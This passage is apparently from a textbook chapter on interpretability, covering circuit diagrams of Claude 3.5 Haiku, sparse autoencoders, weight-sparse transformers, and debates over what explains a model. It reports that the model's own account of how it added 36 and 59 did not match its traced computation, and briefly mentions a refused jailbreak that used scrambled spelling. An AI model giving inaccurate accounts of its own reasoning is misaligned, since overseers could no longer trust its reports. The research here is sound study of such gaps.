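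Bilodeau and colleagues suggest a more direct approach, which is to change the input and run the model again. Suppose the output never changes faster than the input, and someone wants to know whether changing one variable by up to 5% of its range can move the output by at least 1%. If they try $n$ random values in that range, they never raise a false alarm, and they detect a real effect with a probability of at least

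$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2 \times 0.01}{0.05}\right)^n = 1 - 0.6^n.$$

Five tries are enough for a probability of 92%. The number of tries needed rises steeply when several variables can change together. For the ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, answering the same question with a probability of 90% takes about 20,000 runs of the model. That is practical for a small network, but testing every combination of pixels in a whole photograph is not, so someone still has to decide which pixels to test.

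## Circuit diagrams of language models

Circuit diagrams are meant to show the steps between a language model's prompt and its answer. A heat map over the prompt can show which words affected the answer, but not what the model did with them. Circuit diagrams come closer than any other picture of a trained model to showing its computation rather than its structure, because each box stands for a named concept, such as "Texas", and each arrow for that concept's effect on the next box.

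The best-known examples come from Anthropic. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The model completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In their diagram, an arrow runs from "Dallas" to "Texas", and "Texas" and "say a capital" both lead to "say Austin". The researchers also found evidence of a shortcut that skips the Texas step.

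### Learned features in place of units

Because a model's own units may be polysemantic, researchers often start from the learned features of a sparse autoencoder, which expresses a layer's activations $x$ as a combination of a few dictionary items:

$$x \approx \hat{x} = \sum_j z_j d_j.$$

Each $d_j$ is a direction in the space of activations, and $z_j$ is the strength of that learned feature on the current input. In the standard version, training minimises

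$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|.$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises activity, so most of the $z_j$ end up at zero. The dictionary is usually much larger than the layer, often 16 to 64 times the size. A person or a language model then labels each learned feature by reading the texts that activate it.

An autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a network, but not how the network computes the next layer from them. Besides attention layers, a transformer has MLP layers, which process each token's vector separately. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used a relative of the autoencoder called a transcoder, which learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, again with only a few learned features active at a time. In Anthropic's version, each feature takes its input from one layer and can contribute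 to the output of that layer and all later ones. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

### From a prompt to a diagram

Anthropic calls its diagrams attribution graphs. Each one describes how the model produced one token of output for one prompt. The researchers make it like this:

1. Replace the model's MLP layers with the transcoder's learned features, which gives a "replacement model".
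2. Run the prompt through the original model, and fix the attention weights at the values they take. Wherever the transcoder's prediction differs from a layer's real output, add an "error node" that makes up the difference.
3. Calculate how much each active learned feature contributes to the later ones and to the output.
4. Remove the parts that have little influence on the output.
5. Label the learned features that remain, and merge those with similar roles into groups.
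6. Change the activity of a group in the original model, and check whether the effects match the graph.

The replacement model is a surrogate, but it has to imitate every MLP layer and not just the final output. The imitation is not very close. For a small 18-layer model, the replacement model with the largest transcoder predicted the same next token as the original in 50% of cases, on prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. Adding error nodes makes the outputs match exactly for a given prompt, but nobody can say what an error node means.

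Fixing the attention weights (along with some factors that rescale the vectors) turns step 3 into simple arithmetic. If a learned feature $s$ has activation $a_s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight that connects it to a later feature $t$, the arrow between them has the value

$$e_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

and the total input to $t$ is the sum of its incoming arrows. Suppose that "Texas" has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to "say Austin". Its arrow is worth 2. If "say a capital" adds 3 and an error node subtracts 1, the total input to "say Austin" is 4.

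To decide what to remove, the program also has to count influence that travels through several arrows. It turns the sizes of the arrows into shares, so that the arrows into each node add up to 1, and puts the shares in a matrix $P$. If "Dallas" supplies half the input to "Texas", and "Texas" supplies 40% of the input to "say Austin", that route from "Dallas" counts for 20%. Adding up the routes of every length gives

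$$B = P + P^2 + P^3 + \cdots = (I - P)^{-1} - I.$$

Even a short prompt's graph can have millions of arrows. Ameisen and colleagues compared several levels of pruning for one prompt that asked for an acronym. The completeness score below roughly measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from parts still in the graph, rather than from errors and deleted nodes.

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
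|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

A graph small enough to read at a glance therefore leaves out much of the larger graph. The published diagrams are simpler still, because of the grouping in step 5. In another acronym example, the model had to abbreviate "National Digital Analytics Group", and three learned features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts. Only the initial D mattered, so the researchers drew all three features as one box. They tried to automate this grouping, but no method worked well enough.

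Step 6 separates these diagrams from most of the pictures in earlier sections. If the model identifies "Texas" as a step towards "Austin", replacing Texas with another state should change the capital it gives. Lindsey and colleagues found the learned features for California by running the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features on the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

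### How the model adds 36 and 59

Two-digit addition is a good test case because it has only 10,000 possible problems, so researchers can plot a learned feature's activation on all of them. For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph shows parallel routes, and the table lists two of them.

| Route | What it takes from the numbers | Intermediate step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough size | One is near 36, the other near 60 | "near 36 plus near 60" | The sum is near 92 |
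| Last digit | One ends in 6, the other in 9 | "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" | The sum ends in 5 |

There is also a route of medium precision. The results combine to give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. The estimate of 92 is off by 3, but any estimate within 5 of the true sum leads to the right answer once the last digit is known.

The intermediate steps work like entries in a memorised addition table. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs them. A learned feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is above a threshold. Let $h(x, y)$ be the total for the problem $x + y$, measured from the threshold. Because each number contributes separately,

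$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4).$$

A feature for "the sum is 5" should be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, which makes the left side positive. At least one term on the right must then be positive too, so the feature would also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. Detecting a sum therefore takes more than one step, and the addition table supplies the extra one.

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The graph for this conversation contained the same learned features as before, but not the carrying procedure. The reply describes a valid way to reach 95, so checking the arithmetic would not reveal that the model had used a different one. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and developed its method of adding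 separately during training.

Interventions mostly supported the graph. When the researchers suppressed the last-digit features, the rough estimate stayed largely intact, and vice versa. Suppressing "ends in 6" made the model answer 98, as expected if it had used the other number's 9 twice, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. But suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, when the same reasoning predicts 92. The graph was more reliable for predicting which route an intervention would disturb than for predicting the exact answer.

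The graph also helped to explain the model's behaviour in text that wasn't about arithmetic. The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was active in a list of references, just before the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, gives 1995. Replacing this feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9" changed the model's prediction from 1995 to 1998.

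### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for "about a quarter" of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even these cover only a small fraction of what the model was doing. In a July 2026 review of the field, Keller and Eisenmann concluded that methods for explaining language models still fall far short of accounting for all of the models' behaviour.

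Attention is the largest omission. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later has the word "Aunt" again, the model predicts "Sally". The graph correctly traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model drew on that word. The likely reason is that it came after an earlier "Aunt", which the graph can't show because the method takes the attention weights as given. The same problem arose with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because of learned features active on option B, but not how it had recognised 1945 as the right year.

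*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, which Anthropic's researchers published on their website Transformer Circuits Thread in July 2025, fills part of this gap. It explains an attention weight through interactions between learned features, and calculates how much each attention head contributes to an arrow in the graph. With this method the team confirmed some hypotheses that they could not check before, although many questions about attention are still open. Outsiders can also make graphs for models with public weights, using free software that Anthropic announced in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025).

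Error nodes can also hide the important step. When someone used scrambled spelling and capitals to ask Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware, the model refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.

An answer sometimes depends on a learned feature being inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that lead it to say it can't answer, and familiar names suppress them. A graph normally contains only active features, so it would not show this suppression. The researchers found the mechanism by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about "Michael Batkin", a name the model did not recognise.

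The transcoder can also misrepresent the steps it does show. For a prompt about capitals, a graph made with a separate transcoder for each layer contained a chain in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other. Anthropic's cross-layer version merged the repeated Copenhagen features into one early step, and the chain disappeared. The simpler graph is much easier to read, but it is inaccurate if the original model does use such a chain.

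Ameisen and colleagues measured how well the graphs predict the effects of interventions. For pairs of learned features, the influence shown in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching off the earlier feature. One layer after a change, the replacement model and the original responded in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew over later layers. The case studies are easier tests than they may seem, because the researchers usually changed whole groups of features, looked mainly at the direction of the effect, and chose the layer where the intervention had the most impact. Some agreement is also automatic, because the procedure holds part of the network at the values the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put most weight on changes in the model's output, such as the switch from Austin to Sacramento.

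### Whether the learned features are the right ones

All of this assumes that the learned features correspond to something in the model. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested that assumption on artificial data whose true features they knew. They chose 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each data point by combining about 20 of them. Some directions appeared often and others rarely, as seems to happen in real networks. They trained four types of autoencoder on this data, giving each the correct dictionary size and number of active items.

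The autoencoders explained about 71% of the variance in the data (the $R^2$ measure from the income survey, applied to whole vectors). But three of the four types recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, and another type, BatchTopK, recovered 3 of the 3,200.

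The pentagon of five learned features from the toy model of superposition shows how a reconstruction can be accurate and still be wrong. If A and C are both active at full strength, the stored point is

$$A + C = 2\cos 72^\circ \cdot B \approx 0.62\,B.$$

An autoencoder can reconstruct this point perfectly by representing it as B alone, active with a strength of 0.62. That representation is false, but it uses one item instead of two, so the penalty on activity is lower.

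Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues used a different check for these models. They trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B while holding some parts of the autoencoders at or near their random starting values. If the usual tests detect real features, these versions should score much worse than fully trained autoencoders. These are the scores from the main comparison.

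| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Identifying a concept from one learned feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The interpretability score, similar to the test by Tigges and colleagues, measured how well a language model could use a written description of a learned feature to predict which passages would activate it. Guessing would score 0.5. The results suggest that a clear label and a high score are weak evidence that a feature is part of the computation of the model being studied.

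The partly random version that came closest to full training still had plenty of room to learn. It could move each direction up to about 37° from its random start, and at that limit the learned part makes up 0.6 of the direction's length. By comparison, two unrelated directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically overlap by only about 0.02. When the directions could not move at all, the share of variance explained fell to 0.58 and the editing score to between 0.57 and 0.62. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders, and they did not test transcoders.

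One response is to train better autoencoders. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a learned feature stays active when the text is rephrased. They studied TopK autoencoders, which keep the $k$ highest-scoring features for each token and set the rest to zero. In OpenAI's early language model GPT-2, common features nearly always stayed active. For rare features, the rate fell from 64.5% to 49.7% as $k$ rose from 32 to 128, even though reconstruction improved. Many rare features were only just above the cutoff, so a small change in wording could push them below it.

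Huang and colleagues added a training term to keep the features that were active on the original text ranked above the closest competing features on the paraphrase. The survival rate for rare features rose by 8.83 percentage points on new texts, and reconstruction quality changed little. This makes the labels more dependable, but it doesn't establish that the model uses the features. Some rare features may also respond to a particular wording, in which case they should disappear when the wording changes.

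Successful interventions are a stronger reply. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku was given the case of a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and abdominal pain, and suggested asking about visual disturbances. The graph traced this suggestion to learned features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and also showed a rival diagnosis involving the bile ducts. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model instead suggested asking about loss of appetite, which fits the rival diagnosis.

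The partly random autoencoders also did well on an editing test, so a successful edit alone isn't enough. But in that test a program searched for the combination of features that produced the desired edit. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before they measured any effects, which makes a lucky success less likely.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Méloux and colleagues, who warned about plausible explanations of untrained networks, also propose a statistical test to catch them. A researcher applies the same method to $n$ copies of the network with random weights, and counts how many of them, $r$, score at least as well as the trained one. The p-value is

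$$p = \frac{1 + r}{1 + n}.$$

With 20 random copies, the lowest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

Probes are simple classifiers that read some property from a network's activations. In one experiment, probes on every layer of the language model BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance. But none of these results could be distinguished from those for 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Even a random network turns different words into different activations, and a probe can use those differences. The probes therefore did not show that BERT had learned anything about sentiment, though it may have.

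A common way to test a proposed circuit is to switch off everything outside it and see whether the output stays the same. Several circuits in the same network can pass this test. Méloux and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network whose input is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. A alone passes the test, and so does B alone. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because the two are the same size and play identical roles, but further interventions do distinguish them.

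| Version | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 0, A forced to 1 | Input 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both nodes predicts every result. In a large network, however, a backup route may matter only in some contexts, and researchers don't know in advance which interventions will reveal it. Until they do, Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting all the circuits that fit, instead of presenting one as the answer.

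An attribution graph is less prone to this problem, because it would normally include both A and B if both were active. But a similar problem arises from the choice of dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues cite evidence that autoencoders trained on the same data can learn different features, so two research groups might draw different graphs of the same computation.

### Training models to have small circuits

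Another approach avoids the separate dictionary by training a language model whose own parts are easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this by keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after each training step and setting the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained, so each unit had just a few connections. This is closer to Rudin's advice to build an interpretable model from the start than to post-hoc visualisation.

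The researchers trained the models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations. To find the circuit for a task, a program replaced the activations of as many nodes as possible with their averages while keeping performance above a set level. The circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Removing only a task's circuit severely damaged performance on that task.

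One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Early in the network, one unit detects any opening quotation mark, and another activates positively for double marks and negatively for single marks. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the output.

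Another circuit determines whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and treats a high average as a sign of a list inside another list. Gao and colleagues realised that this method should fail on long lists. In simplified form, two open brackets among 20 tokens give the same average as one among 10. The sparse model did fail on long nested lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability, which the diagram did not depict. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment also caused the sparse model to close a simple list twice. The diagram therefore passed both halves of the prediction test.

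*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the best models. For a model of a given size, removing more weights makes the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of non-zero weights has simpler circuits and makes better predictions, but the team has not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, a tiny fraction of the number in Kimi K3. The researchers chose the three circuits they analysed by hand because these seemed simple, and each took about a day's work.

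To extend this work to ordinary models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to apply the change to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. A second experiment, on when a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These results are preliminary. The sparse model is also another stand-in for the ordinary one, so researchers would have to check, as with a transcoder, that the two work in the same way.

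## How showing a model's structure differs from giving its reasons

The sparse model's quotation-mark circuit is small and follows a simple rule, which is to close a string with the mark that opened it. But a simple rule can also have an enormous diagram. Suppose a clinic diagnoses an infection when at least three of five tests are positive. That sentence states the whole rule, yet the smallest decision tree that applies it has 20 leaves. If the clinic runs 21 tests and requires a majority, the smallest tree has 705,432 leaves.

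### Counting the leaves

A branch of a tree for the five tests can end at the third positive or third negative result, because the remaining tests can't change the answer. Each "yes" leaf stands for one sequence of results ending with the third positive.

| When the third positive comes | Earlier results, in any order | "Yes" leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Test 3 | Two positives | 1 |
| Test 4 | Two positives, one negative | 3 |
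| Test 5 | Two positives, two negatives | 6 |

That makes 10 "yes" leaves, and by symmetry there are 10 "no" leaves.

No other tree can manage with fewer. As with the single tree that merged 101 one-test trees, patients who have only just enough positives, but on different tests, can't share a "yes" leaf. There are $\binom{5}{3} = 10$ ways to have exactly three positives. The same argument for three negatives gives the other 10. For any odd number of tests $n$, with $k = (n+1)/2$, the smallest tree has

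$$2\binom{n}{k} = \binom{n}{k} + \binom{n}{k-1} = \binom{n+1}{(n+1)/2}$$

leaves. For $n = 5$ this is $\binom{6}{3} = 20$, and for $n = 21$ it is $\binom{22}{11} = 705{,}432$. Looking at each of those leaves for one second would take just over eight days.

The tree and the sentence give the same answer for every patient, so comparing their outputs cannot distinguish them. The tree also shows which test to do next and when to stop, which the sentence does not. But only the sentence states the rule. Someone reading the tree has to work out the rule by noticing that every "yes" path contains eleven positives.

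Part of the trouble comes from drawing a tree. If branches can rejoin, the graph needs only one node for each combination of positives and negatives found so far, or 121 nodes and two leaves for the 21 tests. The counting is fairly easy to see when these are laid out as a grid. A program can produce this graph by merging identical branches, without using the fact that the rule is a count. Rejoining doesn't always help this much, though. The appendicitis forest's graph still had more than a million nodes.

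Neither the tree nor the sentence gives the reason for an individual patient's diagnosis. For someone who is positive on tests 1, 2 and 4 only, those three results are the sufficient reason, but the path through the tree also includes the irrelevant negative result on test 3. For someone who is positive on all 21 tests, any eleven of the results are a sufficient reason, so there are 352,716 sufficient reasons, and the general rule is a far better explanation than a list of them.

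### Three levels and three kinds of transparency

The neuroscientist David Marr gave a well-known account of such differences in his 1982 book *Vision*. He argued that understanding an information-processing system means describing it at three levels:

- **The task** is the problem the system solves, and why it needs solving in that form. The clinic wants a diagnosis that survives a faulty test. If each test is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of five is wrong only 0.86% of the time.
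- **The algorithm** is the procedure, together with the way it represents information. The clinic could follow the tree, keep a running count, or add up all five results and compare the total with three.
- **The physical realisation** is whatever carries out the procedure, such as a nurse with a pencil or a computer chip.

Knowing the task helps even when the rule is already clear. If the clinic adds two more tests, neither the tree nor the wording of "at least three of five" determines whether the new rule should be "at least three of seven" or "at least four of seven". Someone who knows that the rule is meant to outvote faulty tests will choose four.

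In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), the philosopher Kathleen Creel made a related distinction between three kinds of transparency in computer programs. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm that the whole program follows. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code realises that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened when the program ran on one occasion, with particular data and hardware.

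Run transparency matters because the way a program runs on a particular machine can change a decision. Computers store most decimals only approximately. In the usual 64-bit arithmetic, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in that order gives a total slightly above the stored value of 0.6, while adding them in reverse order gives exactly that value. If a lender approves every score above 0.6, two machines that use the same formula but add in different orders can reach different decisions about the same applicant.

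The pictures in the earlier sections fit these schemes roughly as follows.

| Picture | Marr's level | Creel's kind of transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Diagram of one decision tree | Algorithm | Functional, if the tree is small enough to grasp |
| One applicant's path in bold | Algorithm, for one input | Run, apart from the hardware |
| Drawings of all the trees in a forest | Algorithm, without the vote | Structural |
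| A network's layers and weights | Realisation | Structural |
| Activations and attention maps | Realisation, for one input | Run |
| Attribution graph | Algorithm, for one prompt | Run, with clues to the algorithm |
| Effect plot or surrogate tree | Part of the task | None |
| Gradient heat map | Part of the task, near one input | None |
| Feature visualisation | Part of one unit's task | None |

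The last three rows count as "part of the task" because these pictures show how an output depends on an input, but not why anyone would want that output. A surrogate tree contains an algorithm, but it is the surrogate's, not the model's. Where to place weights is also debatable, because Marr's lowest level is strictly the hardware, which none of these pictures shows, but people who apply his scheme to networks usually treat units and weights as the realisation.

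Attribution graphs are the hardest to classify, because they combine a procedure with labels for what its steps represent. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes algorithmic interpretability, which aims to find the procedure, from representational interpretability, which aims to find what the internal states represent. The second kind divides into finding the concepts a system uses and finding its attitudes to whole propositions. A box labelled "Texas" names a concept, but a propositional account would also have to establish, for instance, that the model takes Dallas to be in Texas.

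A paper can describe its method as mechanistic and still show only the model's structure. According to *Mechanistic?* (2024), Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability", and the first article to use the term publicly set out to explain units in terms of their weights. Later definitions still imply a search for causal mechanisms, but many papers now use the term for any inspection of a model's insides. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the field still has no shared formal definition of a mechanistic description.

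### A chip with nothing hidden

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested how far someone can get from the realisation to the other two levels in a system that engineers already understand completely. They used the standard methods of neuroscience to analyse the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and the Commodore 64.

The data were better than any neuroscientist could expect to get from a brain. A group called Visual6502 had dissolved the chip's casing, photographed the silicon through a microscope and worked out how all 3,510 transistors connect. The group's simulation records the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, producing about 1.5 gigabytes of data per simulated second. It is accurate enough to run old video games, so Jonas and Kording used Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as the chip's "behaviours".

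They also knew what a good answer would look like. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for instance by using its arithmetic unit to add the numbers in two registers (small internal stores). The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. Computer science undergraduates learn this hierarchy.

| Analysis | What it found | What it missed or got wrong |
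|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several apparent types, including transistors that store data | The chip has only one physical type of transistor |
| Removing one transistor at a time | Some transistors that only one game needs | These do general work such as adding |
| Comparing each transistor's switching with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few strong relationships | The five examples shown have no direct role in setting brightness |
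| Correlating 64 transistors | Almost no correlation between pairs, but strong coordination overall | What the coordination is for |
| Averaging activity by region | Rhythms much like those of a brain | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's | Some true links, such as from the registers to the accumulator, which holds results | The link from the accumulator back to the registers, in Pitfall |
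| Summarising all activity in six components | Components that follow the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | How the chip processes instructions |

The removal experiment is the most instructive because it is an intervention, not just a search for correlations. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games from starting. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two of the games. A researcher who knew nothing about chips might see this real, repeatable effect and wrongly describe one of the 385 as a Donkey Kong transistor.

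Jonas and Kording concluded that the analyses revealed interesting structure but did not come close to explaining how the microprocessor fetches and decodes instructions. They did not dismiss the wiring diagram, because they needed it to build the simulation. A description can therefore be good enough to reproduce a system perfectly without making it understandable.

Some of the failure came from the choice of experiments. The researchers simulated only the start-up of the games, which use many of the chip's functions at once. They acknowledge that removing transistors might have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single arithmetic operation. Anthropic's study of two-digit addition had this advantage.

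### Whether the lesson carries over to neural networks

Some methods for studying brains are also used to study artificial networks. Keller and Eisenmann point out that linear probes are essentially the same as a technique brain researchers were already using in 2006. Another method, which compares the patterns of activity that different inputs produce, was used in brain research before it was applied to artificial networks. If these tools mislead people about a chip, they could also mislead people about a network.

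*Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, an essay by a neuroscientist, argues that the chip is a poor model for either brains or networks. Engineers design each layer of a computer so that people working on the other layers can ignore it. A programmer writing a game doesn't think about transistors, and a chip designer doesn't think about barrels rolling down ramps, so there is little reason to expect a transistor's activity to match anything on the screen. Training, by contrast, adjusts all of a network's weights together, in small steps, according to how well the whole network performs. The essay suggests that this ties the network's internals more closely to the things it deals with. It also notes that researchers have found far more in networks than in the chip, including units they can label and changes that steer the output predictably.

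The chip also differs from a trained network in where the rules it follows are stored, which strengthens this objection. The rules of Donkey Kong are in the game's program, and the same chip also runs Pitfall, so nobody could learn either game's rules from the chip's wiring. A trained network's weights do contain what it has learned, although a language model's prompt also acts partly as a program.

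The objection makes a persuasive case for where to look, but a weaker one about what researchers have found. The essay acknowledges that its explanation of why training should make networks readable is a conjecture. Some of the apparent patterns may also be illusory, because several popular methods produce plausible explanations even of untrained networks. The essay concludes only that researchers can find internal variables that track the world and can sometimes steer them, but can't trace an outcome to its causes as clearly as an engineer can for a car's ignition.

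Seol (2026) draws a much stronger conclusion from the chip in *The Giant Hippocampus*. Seol, an independent researcher, argues that researchers who use attention maps, probes and activation patching (replacing some activations with those from another input) repeat the neuroscientists' mistake. In Seol's view, they lack a prior theory of which structures do which jobs, so designers should build models from distinct modules with known purposes. Seol adds that size makes the problem worse, since GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, about 50 million times as many as the chip has transistors.

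The proposal for modules is reasonable, but the diagnosis is too broad. It groups activation patching with methods that only find correlations, even though activation patching is an intervention. The argument from size is also weaker than it looks, because the majority rule is no harder to state for 101 tests than for five. Size matters less than whether a short description exists and whether anyone can find it.

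*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) offers a more useful response to the same problem, though it cites Marr and not the chip study. It separates claims that researchers often conflate. Researchers can find information in a part without showing that the model uses it, show that a part matters without showing what it does, and know what each part does without knowing how the parts depend on one another.

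Experiments on animals show why the second and third steps need care. In zebra finches, temporarily silencing one brain region disrupts singing at once, but birds with permanent damage to that region soon sing again. The sudden silencing also disturbs other regions, which makes the silenced one look more essential than it is. In mice preparing a movement, activity in a motor region recovers quickly after researchers silence one side, but not after they silence both. Researchers needed both experiments to discover that each side can restore the other. Later parts of a language model can also partly compensate for attention heads that researchers have switched off.

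Hu and colleagues advise researchers to state exactly what operation a part performs, then predict which later quantities an intervention will change and which it will not. The supposed Donkey Kong transistor would fail this test. If it is part of an adder, removing it should spoil additions in any program that uses that adder, not just Donkey Kong. Hu and colleagues also report that the algorithm a circuit follows can stay fairly consistent across training and across models of different sizes, even when different components carry it out. A description of the algorithm may therefore still be correct after retraining, even if a diagram of the components is out of date.

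Even careful interventions may not be enough. The Transmitter's *Trading places*, an essay on a neuroscience news site, cites results showing that the number of interventions needed to fully understand a circuit can grow exponentially with the number of units. In the worst case, a backup route might matter only when one particular combination of parts is off, and 30 parts have over a billion combinations. The essay also cites experiments in which an intervention tied a function to the wrong part of a network. Researchers who can read the weights don't have to try every combination blindly, so the worst case needn't be typical, but a handful of successful interventions can't rule out unexpected behaviour.

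### What counts as an explanation

These arguments reflect a disagreement about what an explanation has to do. Rudin advises using a model that people can understand, which makes the model its own explanation. This works very well for the clinic's rule. Anyone who knows the rule can diagnose every patient, find the reasons for any diagnosis and work out what would change it. Since there is no second model, the explanation can't disagree with the model it explains.

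Marques-Silva objects that displaying a model, even a simple one, doesn't give the reason for an output. Someone still has to compute it, because a path through a decision tree can include redundant tests. One of his examples is a small tree with three input variables. The first two can be 0 or 1, and the third can be 0, 1 or 2.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any | any | 0.5 |
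| 0 | any | 0 or 2 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 4.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.25 |

For the input $(1, 1, 2)$, the output is 0.5 only because $x_1 = 1$, and the other two variables make no difference. But if every input is equally likely, the Shapley value of $x_1$ is 0, while those of $x_2$ and $x_3$ are −0.0625 and −0.25. If $x_1$ becomes known first, the expected output falls from 0.8125 to 0.5. If it becomes known after $x_3$, the expected output rises from 0.25 to 0.5. The Shapley value of $x_1$ is 0 because these falls and rises cancel when averaged over all possible orders.

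Marques-Silva regards such scores as misleading. They correctly measure how each value moves the average prediction, but most people who ask why they got an output of 0.5 want to know what determined it. The example also supports Rudin to some extent, because a reader can find the reason in a table this small without any software, and can see that the scores don't give it. Rudin's position and Marques-Silva's diverge for larger models, where the reader still has the whole model but can no longer find the reasons in it.

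On a third view, the one behind the prediction test, an explanation is whatever supports correct predictions, even after an intervention. The Transmitter gives the example of L-DOPA, a drug that eases the symptoms of Parkinson's disease by raising dopamine levels and can also cause headaches. Headaches might therefore help to predict which patients will improve. But if a doctor treats the headaches with a painkiller, the improvement continues, so the headaches don't explain the improvement. Dopamine does, because predictions based on dopamine still hold after the intervention.

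This view suits circuit diagrams, and it gives researchers something to test. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) similarly argues that networks contain explanations which researchers can extract, and that these must be causal and falsifiable. Applied strictly, though, the standard would count the tree with 705,432 leaves as an explanation of the majority rule, since a patient enough reader could use it to predict every diagnosis and the effect of every edit. Most people would also require an explanation to be short enough for its audience to use.

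Some sceptics doubt that large models have short explanations, and AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that complex systems do not easily reduce to simple mechanisms. A counting argument gives this some support. If 21 tests each have two outcomes, there are $2^{21} = 2{,}097{,}152$ possible sets of results. A rule assigns "yes" or "no" to each set, so there are $2^{2{,}097{,}152}$ possible rules. A text of 1,000 characters, at eight bits each, can distinguish at most $2^{8000}$ of them, so almost none of the rules can be stated that briefly. But trained models aren't a random sample of possible rules, because they learn from data that have regularities. The circuits for closing quotation marks and adding two numbers show that some parts of a language model have short descriptions, though nobody knows what share of the model's behaviour such descriptions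 cover.

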